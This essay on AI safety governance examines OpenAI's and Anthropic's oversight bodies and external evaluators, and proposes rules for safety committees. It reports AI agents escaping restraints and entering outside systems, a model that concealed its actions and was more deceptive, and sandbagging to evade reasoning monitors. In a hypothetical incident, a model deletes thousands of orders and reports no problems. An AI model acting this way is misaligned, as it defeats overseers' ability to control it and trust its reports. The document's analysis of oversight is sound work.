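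In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to O'Brien, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. California's memorandum named only two people, the state's attorney general and Kolter. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But they also made the committee harder to abolish or weaken, because doing so would give both states a reason to object.

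The agreements put Kolter on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the for-profit company, although he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. The committee's other three members also sat on OpenAI's board. This gives them better access and more authority than an outside panel such as Axon's ethics board had. But a member who helps direct the business may have to consider a plan to raise money one day and a delay that would upset investors the next. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but he also thought the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper.

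Outsiders cannot settle that question from the committee's record. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Applying this rule consistently avoids selective praise, but it also hides how often the committee refuses to approve a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences the company indirectly, by electing directors. It elects four of the seven, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Common shareholders elect two, currently chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders elect one. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. According to Anthropic (2026), they hold no shares in the company and are independent of its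 management and investors.

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, but in early October 2026 one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a release, he would have decided the matter. Directors need not vote according to who elected them, and the vacancy may not last, but while the trust leaves a seat empty, it lacks the majority that gives it power.

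Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a particular model. If the trustees learned of a serious problem two days before a model's release, they would need a quicker remedy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Outsiders cannot check which decisions this covers, because the trust agreement is not public.

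In practice the trustees also act as advisers. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but Daniela Amodei stressed that his judgement would help the company anticipate and respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. A trustee can do both jobs, but may later have to judge a policy he helped write, much as the World Bank's ombudsman office risked investigating policies it had advised on.

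People disagree about how strong the trust is. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, noted that critics still questioned the trust's structure. In Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the private trust agreement allows some large majority of shareholders to dissolve it. If so, the trust could resist a few impatient investors, but not a large majority who thought it was costing shareholders too much.

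In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put growing pressure on its unusual governance. Investors will want to know who can overrule the directors, which is a good reason to publish the agreement.

It is less clear who reviews releases at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot by METR, a research group that assesses risks from AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from misaligned AI agents (those with aims their developers did not intend) working inside the four companies. It covered only one month of internal use, so it cannot replace a body that decides whether a model is fit to release.

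### What the companies and their overseers said in public

In 2026, OpenAI made public statements about its models in its own name, and an Anthropic trustee praised Anthropic's governance. The chair of OpenAI's oversight committee did not comment publicly on a series of incidents, and a new member of the committee disclaimed any endorsement.

OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra are the clearest example of a company speaking for itself. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous abilities. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm"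 for the model to be released.

As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap based on an incident that summer, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

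OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misconduct. When testers pushed Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. The overview thus gave readers the standard OpenAI had applied, much of its evidence and some of the remaining risks. It is close to a finding in form, but OpenAI stood to profit from the release.

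OpenAI did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in either post. In September 2024, it had reported that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for an earlier model, o1. OpenAI did not say what the members thought, but many readers would have taken the statement as approval. By leaving the committee out in 2026, OpenAI avoided relying on its credibility. But the posts came without anything like an audit committee's report, so readers did not learn whether the committee had met, what it had seen or how it had voted.

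An overseer's praise can arise naturally, as it did when Bernanke was appointed. In Anthropic's announcement, he said the company had "created a unique governance structure" to try to ensure that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. He was praising only the aims of the trust he was joining. Almost anyone who accepts such an appointment says something kind about it, so the remark is very weak evidence about Anthropic. It probably did little harm, although his first public act as a trustee was a compliment in a company announcement.

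Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trust a more regular place to speak. The report opens with a foreword by Daniela Amodei, followed by the company's assessment of its own progress and a closing commentary from the trust. An annual commentary is a good place for the trust to report findings, since readers will expect it and notice if it disappears. But trustees who write the closing section of a company's account of its achievements have to work harder to avoid seeming to approve the rest. They could do so by listing which of the company's claims they had and had not checked.

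Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026, took a different approach from Bernanke's. Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on his blog that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI’s safety practices in particular". He asked the world to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

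His reasons for joining make this disclaimer believable. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger if it responded well. Somebody with those views might join either a careful or a careless company, so outsiders can infer little about OpenAI's practices from his decision.

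Christiano's statement also included mild praise for OpenAI. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues, though he could hardly have tested this yet. No disclaimer can stop people from trusting OpenAI more because he is there. On balance, though, his candour should make his later decisions more informative. He has publicly named a 15% chance of catastrophe, so if he votes to release a model, outsiders will learn more from his vote than from that of a member who was always expected to agree.

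Christiano also advises the US government on AI. According to Ammon News, he would continue that work but recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from model evaluations. Without the recusal, he might have helped the government test a model that he had already voted to release.

By early September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restraints several times and entered outside computer systems without its researchers knowing. The Ammon News article reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his views. The previous year, he had talked to the Associated Press about the committee's powers but refused to discuss its proceedings. His silence is consistent with that refusal, so it is poor evidence of whether he was satisfied or alarmed.

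Without breaking confidentiality about releases, Kolter could, for example, have told reporters when the committee learned of the incidents and whether it was reviewing them. The journalists had asked the company for the chair's views, so when the company did not reply, readers could not tell whether he had declined to comment or had never received the question.

Unlike the chair in the launch film, none of these overseers vouched for a particular model. Bernanke praised a governance structure and Christiano praised people's attitudes. Both statements are less specific than "This model is safe", so they are less likely to mislead someone deciding whether to use a model.

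### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), the new version was more deceptive than earlier ones and did not tell people about some actions it had or had not taken.

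Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists that it is difficult to train a model to stay within the scope of its task without making it give up at the first obstacle. Jain works for the company, so the roles were divided as they were for the Astra release, with management speaking for the company.

It is not clear who made the decision. The committee may have refused approval, managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to vote, or the two may have agreed. OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own choice, and in one sense it was, since the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

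It would be useful for outsiders to know who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because a public refusal makes a committee's approvals more credible. If Kolter's committee stopped the model, it deserves some credit that it has not received. If managers did, the credit belongs to them, and the episode does not show that the committee works. One line saying who decided would have been enough, and it need not have revealed anyone's vote.

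### Three dismissed researchers write to the overseers

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had chosen these bodies because the bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. They believed the dismissals had directly affected safety by making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

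The researchers' argument is mainly about how overseers get information. They say researchers inside the company see dangers first and depend on outside experts to work out what to do about them. If employees can no longer tell which conversations might get them fired, they will talk less, and problems will take longer to reach anyone who can act. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back.

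They also answered several accusations:

- They denied leaking information for an article about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on limiting such designs.
- Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said that OpenAI was still writing its policies at the time and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.
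- Mikita Balesni had talked to other companies about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. They said he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Jasmine Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. They said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

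This is one side of a dispute. The researchers were responding to versions of events then circulating, and they did not say in their letter which of these, if any, OpenAI gave as its formal reasons. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had ever raised with them. OpenAI may have had evidence that they did not address. A company also has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they work on safety. The committee would need both accounts before judging this case.

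The committee may not be fully detached from the events. Balesni said board members knew about his work with other companies, and the committee's members sit on OpenAI's boards. Any member who had discussed that work with him could be a witness and should probably recuse themselves from reviewing his dismissal.

The committee's public response matters too, because employees with concerns are probably watching. The chair could confirm, without taking a side on the dismissals, that the committee has received the letter and is finding out whether staff still feel able to raise problems.

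### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators have been more forthcoming than either company's own overseers. METR published at least three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In the first, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR later updated the review and kept both versions available, with an explanation of the differences.

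In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting on unintended aims. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that this risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

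The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a test that would report low risk either way is not evidence that the risk is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic might conclude that the safeguards were working.

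The reviewers disclosed that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

An unused veto can still matter. Suppose an evaluator as accurate as committee A reviews 1,000 releases, 900 of them adequate. It approves 865 and criticises 135. If the companies block every critical review, the published approvals are still right about 99% of the time, but the public doesn't see the warnings about 90 of the 100 inadequate releases. An evaluator may also soften its criticism to avoid a veto, which would make its approvals less reliable. Anthropic let a fairly harsh review appear, which is evidence against both worries in this case, but doesn't show what the company would have done with a harsher one.

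METR's terms improved soon afterwards. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Anthropic also provided company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

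In November METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

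A related METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research worried people in the field and led to calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's agreement with Anthropic is more persuasive because readers have seen METR criticize when it is not convinced.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors ten days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other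 findings it could mean that people use a model for weeks before they learn what was wrong with it.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It introduced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describing the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) set out the details of each project in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

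| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
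| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with a public report on released models only |

The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. The rules on conflicts of interest and publication determine how independently the four organisations can examine OpenAI.

OpenAI's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and they provide for cooling-off periods. Such rules are useful in a small field where people often change employers. Balesni, for instance, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to work at the company has a reason to judge it leniently, and a cooling-off period weakens that reason.

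Some ties between organisations are harder to remove. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods designed to stop models from scheming, and it will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it may make Apollo slow to doubt methods it helped to test. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thought Goodfire's project looked a lot like contract work, which is acceptable if readers know that it is contract work.

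OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions, so its members will know whether a redaction hid something important even when the public does not. Because the committee judges such disputes, it has one more reason not to defend OpenAI in public.

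Apollo has unusually detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions at lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and the right to report refusals discourages the company from refusing too often.

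The rule on who may talk to Apollo is more worrying. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who fears her manager would therefore have to let OpenAI know she wanted to talk. By contrast, employees of listed American companies can take accounting concerns to the audit committee anonymously.

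Critics focused on these limits. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. She argued that employees can point out what assessors have missed. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen four credible organisations without being forced to, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

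OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. A company can reasonably begin with a narrow pilot, especially when outsiders will see its most sensitive systems, but Altman had publicly promised something broader two months earlier.

By 4 December, the limits were already affecting what the public could expect to learn. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo's most useful conclusion may be a precise account of what it could not examine, and OpenAI should not present the project as evidence that its models passed.

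Fuller access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objected that people were already discussing how to verify and audit safety claims, though companies seldom make claims clear enough to verify. The science of losing control of AI is young, she argued, and has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's revenue against a published standard, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect. Cotra wanted companies to publish their evidence about risk so that other researchers could examine it and standards could develop. Evaluators would still be needed for material too dangerous or confidential to publish, but the public would depend less on their word for everything else.

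## Proposed separation norms for AI safety committees

Until AI companies publish much more of their evidence, outsiders will have to rely partly on what overseers tell them. Kolter, Bernanke and Christiano did not vouch for particular models in 2026, but their successors might unless a written rule prevents it. The eight norms below are proposals for such rules, suited to a committee like the one in the launch case, which reviews models before release and can delay them.

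1. No committee member holds a communications, sales, product or lobbying role at the company, and no member appears in launch material.
2. The committee issues findings. It does not endorse the company or its products.
3. The committee uses one form and one timetable for every decision, whether it approves a release, attaches conditions or delays it.
4. The committee controls its conclusions. The company may correct facts and ask for redactions on security grounds, and the committee logs each request.
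5. The company cites a finding only with a link to the full published text.
6. A named company officer, not a committee member, defends the company's releases.
7. A member who has publicly defended a release stands aside when the committee reviews its failures.
8. A member who leaves the committee makes any statement about leaving through her own channels, not the company's.

### Keeping members out of company publicity

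AAHRPP's accreditation rules already keep people who bring in business off the boards that review research on human subjects. The ban on communications, sales, product and lobbying roles applies the same idea to AI companies. The ban on launch material goes further, because it restricts what members do as well as what jobs they hold. Its closest precedent is how accountants treat the advocacy threat. Launch material would include films, press releases, product events and presentations to investors, but not a web page that lists the members and their qualifications. Companies have a reason to want more than that. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) noted in *How to design an AI ethics board* that celebrities would add "glamor" to a board, which the company could use for public relations.

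Under this rule, the chair would not have appeared in the launch film, and she would not have received a draft script before the vote. The script matters because preparing to argue a side was enough to shift the debaters' beliefs. The main drawback is a loss of expertise, because product managers, who know how customers use a model, could give evidence to the committee but not vote.

The rule also misses some conflicts of interest. OpenAI's first safety committee, in 2024, included the chief executive and five managers of technical and safety work. The rule would have excluded the chief executive, who speaks for the company as part of his job, but not the heads of the safety teams, who would still have reviewed their own work. A company therefore also needs ordinary independence rules.

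If committee members do not defend a release, somebody else has to. In financial reporting, the chief executive and chief financial officer present the results to investors. In medical research, the one-way veto leaves the hospital's director responsible for going ahead with a trial. An AI company could name its head of safety as the person who answers for each release. Otherwise managers can answer criticism by saying that the committee approved the model, and reporters will then call the chair. The drawback is that people will believe the head of safety less than they would believe the chair, though with good reason, since she works for the company.

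Members also need a way to leave without giving the company a last endorsement. A press release that thanks a departing member and quotes a kind word from her could make a resignation in protest look friendly. The Axon members avoided this by publishing their statement through the Policing Project. Outsiders can still hear both sides if each uses its own channel. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they disputed in their letter. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, Koch (2026) adds that one of them said the company had stopped trusting him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but they would know less if only the company had spoken.

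A departing member may be bitter or unfair, and the company could not check her statement in advance. But her duty of confidentiality would still apply, and the company could reply. The rule would achieve little if her pay or shares depended on her silence.

### What the committee publishes

The rule against endorsements follows the SEC's 1999 decision to let audit committees describe their work and make a recommendation without saying they believed the accounts were right. A safety committee can likewise approve a release in its finding without calling the model safe. Some readers will consider such a finding less helpful than a plain yes or no, and a journalist may still write that the committee "cleared" the model.

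If the committee had to publish all its findings in the same form and on the same timetable, it could not praise the launches it likes and stay silent about the rest. For example, it could publish every finding five working days after the vote, and the company could not release a model before then. After Tuesday's vote in the launch case, the film would have had to wait until the following Tuesday. Audit committees' yearly reports similarly follow a set form and timetable. A week's delay is a drawback in an industry that moves this quickly, and urgent security fixes would need an exemption.

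*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, offers the most detailed model for who controls the conclusions. A company could correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points in the process. The final record would include the company's objections where appropriate, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. A safety committee could give the company two days to comment and then publish a log of how many redactions the company requested, on what grounds, and whether they affect the conclusions.

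This rule guards against the company vetoing a finding without outsiders knowing, and against the committee softening its criticism to avoid a veto. It also means the company could not stop the committee from publishing a mistaken conclusion, so the company should be able to publish its reply beside the finding.

The rule on links is like NOAA's rule that its certified distributors may not present certification as an endorsement. Without it, the company could quote the committee's sentence about biological misuse and leave out the tests the committee never saw. Most people will not follow a link, and a film cannot usefully include one, so the company should leave findings out of films. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could instead publish an audit summary that the auditor confirms is fair. More people would read a summary, but a safety committee that approved the company's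 wording would be helping to write its publicity.

### A finding for the launch case

Under these rules, the committee could have published the following 150-word finding instead of appearing in the film. In this example, the committee attached one condition to its approval.

> The committee approves version 2.3 of the model for public release, with one condition. Four members voted for approval, and one voted against, wanting the company to meet the condition first. We met four times over ten days, read the company's results on 40 tests and questioned its engineers. We ran no tests ourselves. Our standard was the company's release policy. The model stayed below the policy's thresholds for biological and cyber misuse. One test suggested that it sometimes conceals its mistakes. The engineers think the test is faulty, and we do not know whether they are right. The company must rerun it within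 30 days. We did not examine long unsupervised tasks. At the company's request, we removed details of one cyber test for security reasons, which did not change our conclusions. This finding expires after six months, or sooner if the company materially changes the model.

The company would probably most like to remove the sentence saying that the committee ran no tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Even at the lowest level, an auditor typically spends several weeks on a system and runs its own tests. Readers should know that a committee that spends ten days reading the company's results gives less assurance than that.

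The expiry date also follows their advice. They point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Once the finding expired, the company would have to stop citing it until the committee had reviewed it again.

### If the model causes an incident

Suppose that in the third week after launch, before the company has rerun the disputed test, a drug wholesaler leaves the model to tidy its order records over a weekend. The model deletes 4,000 live orders but reports no problems on Monday morning, and several pharmacies run short of insulin.

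The company's head of safety answers the newspapers. She can explain what happened, apologise, or argue that the wholesaler should not have left the model unattended. If she adds that the safety committee approved the release, she has to link to its finding. Readers will then see that the committee did not examine long unsupervised tasks and that one test had raised a doubt about concealed mistakes.

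The committee announces only that it has opened a review and when it will vote. It can ask for the rerun without waiting for the 30 days to pass. If the model again appears to conceal mistakes in the test, the committee could require the company to block unattended use until it fixes the problem. The committee would publish that decision on the same form and timetable as the original approval.

All five members can take part, because none of them defended the release in public. If the chair had appeared in the film, she would have to stand aside, though she could still answer the others' questions, as a conflicted member of an institutional review board can. Schuett and colleagues also say that ethics board members must abstain when they have a conflict of interest. A vote, a signature on a finding, or a factual correction about the committee's own work should not count as a public defence.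 If votes and signatures counted, almost nobody would be left to review a failure. A company could reasonably ask for the same recusal from a member who had publicly attacked the release, since she too would have a position to defend.

Recusing the chair would deprive the committee of its best-informed member and remove only part of the bias. Three of the remaining four also voted for the release, and research on escalation of commitment suggests that people who prefer a course of action may stick with it whether or not they defended it publicly. After a serious incident, the committee could have the dissenting member lead the review, or bring in an outside evaluator.

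In the same week, the engineer discovers that her team ran one of the cyber tests on an earlier version of the model. She has seen the committee publish a doubt that the company's engineers did not share, so she has some reason to think it will listen to her. If she is right, part of the finding rests on a test of a different model, and the committee has to withdraw that part and say why.

The committee can still be embarrassed under this finding. Reporters will ask why four members let the model go out before the rerun when the fifth wanted to wait. That question is fair, and they can ask it because the finding recorded the dissent. After the film, they would instead have asked why the chair called the model safe, and the committee would have had to answer for a claim it never voted on.

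### Objections

Many committee members will be scientists who believe, reasonably, that experts should explain AI to the public. The norms leave them free to teach, publish research, describe how the committee works and give evidence to legislators about risks in general. They could also explain a published finding to a journalist, provided they added no praise. But the public would lose the personal opinions of the people outside the company who know a new model best. Some good candidates may decline to serve because of this restriction. A company that wants an expert in its film can ask a scientist who has no part in the review.

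Other critics will say that silence makes people suspicious, and it often does, particularly when nobody knows whether a review is under way. The norms therefore require the committee to publish something after every decision. Between decisions, it can confirm that it has learned of an incident and say when it expects to report. It should also have its own address for press enquiries, so reporters need not rely on the company to pass on their questions, as they did with Kolter.

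Separation is harder when committee members are also company directors, because directors owe duties to the company and might feel bound to defend it in a crisis or withhold a finding that would hurt it. Audit committee members have the same duties, but they leave managers to defend the company's results. A board can also adopt the norms as company policy, so that a director who follows them is carrying out the board's decision. A director who thought a finding would ruin the company would still need legal advice, and the answer may vary with the place of incorporation and the company's stated purpose. Including some members who are not directors would reduce the problem, though the committee might have less power.

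Companies will also object that publishing delays reveals secrets. Competitors would learn that a delayed model exists, and criminals could learn what to look for from an explanation of the danger. OpenAI voluntarily announced that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so companies do not always consider this information too sensitive to share. But if disclosure poses a serious risk, the committee could publish a count of its decisions every six months, without naming the delayed models.

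Even a bare count would be informative. With the invented numbers used earlier, the careful committee A refuses 13.5% of releases and the compliant committee B refuses 2.9%. Over 20 reviews, A has about a 5.5% chance of refusing none and B has about a 55.5% chance, so B is about ten times as likely to approve all 20. The count would help people judge how much to trust the committee's approvals in general, though it would not help them judge a particular model.

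The last worry is that formal wording may become empty, as it largely did in audit committees' reports. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger for AI audits. If standards are too rigid, auditors tick boxes and miss real risks, and if they are too loose, companies shop for favourable opinions. A safety committee can reduce the danger by using a form that requires details specific to each model, such as which tests raised doubts, what the committee did not examine and why members disagreed. Every few years, it could also give an outsider past findings with the names removed and ask which models later caused trouble. If the outsider did no better than chance, the form would probably need changing. Some findings will still be repetitive because some releases are minor.

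### Which norms a company could relax

A small company could relax several of these rules without losing much. It could exempt minor updates from the five-day wait, or cover a month of them in one finding. If it has only three reviewers, recusing one may leave too few for a proper discussion, so it could borrow an outside reviewer for that case. A departing member and the company could issue a joint statement if both wanted one, as long as the member could also publish her own. On social media, where space is short, a link to a page that lists all the findings would be enough.

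The company should keep the ban on launch appearances even if it relaxes everything else, because it loses almost nothing by doing so and a promotional film is hard to take back. The committee must also control its own conclusions. If managers can rewrite a finding, publishing it on time and linking to it will only spread the company's view under the committee's name.

### How earlier proposals compare

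Schuett and colleagues set out a wide range of options for AI ethics boards and discuss how each might affect risk. They suggest that a board could review particular releases much as an institutional review board reviews research. They also propose that a company should need a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and should never remove one for a substantive decision. The eight norms need that protection, because otherwise managers could replace a committee whose findings they disliked.

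They see publicity partly as a form of pressure. A board without binding powers could publish its decisions and hope for a public outcry, or its members could threaten to resign. These tactics may work once or twice, but if a board publishes only when it is angry, people will take its silence as approval. Routine publication is less dramatic but avoids that problem.

They also point out that a board inside the company has no legal power to enforce its decisions and depends on good relationships with managers or directors. This counts against the norms, because a board that refuses to help with launches and publishes its doubts may lose some of that goodwill. The norms are therefore safer for a committee that already has the power to delay a release.

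Internal audit is a quieter form of oversight. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works and reports to the board of directors. He acknowledged that the team adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), examined practical choices, including who should do the work and how to balance their independence against the need to protect sensitive information.

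An internal audit team would make a safety committee less dependent on managers for information. But Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The company should therefore not use them for public endorsements either.

The Brundage proposal focuses more on money and access than on publicity. It would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the AI company they audit, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between companies and auditors, and find ways to pay auditors that do not leave them dependent on the companies they examine. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if companies buy more audits, but they also have practical experience of the problems they describe. The paper states that being listed as an author does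 not imply agreement with every claim, or any endorsement by the author's employer. A safety committee needs to take similar care when it lends its name to something.

### What current rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework that sorts models into tiers for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, but it had not published tiers for any of its major releases since then. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It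 had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

Whether a company has broken a separation norm may depend on how the norm is worded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". A company could weaken a separation norm with a similar qualifier, such as a promise that committee members will avoid launch material "where appropriate". A useful norm leaves out such qualifiers and states its exceptions in advance.

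OpenAI uses the same framework as its public summary for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Parts of the framework resemble the proposed norms. When OpenAI judges that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold, much like the expiry line in the model finding. The company reconsiders its reports on its most capable models every six months and publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

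The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee a narrower role. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to the committee for oversight, while the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. Advice from outside experts is optional. The framework has no rule on what committee members may say in public.

The White House Accord comes closer to requiring a safety committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The board committee receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. These four layers establish who reports to whom inside the company, but not what the committee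 tells the public.

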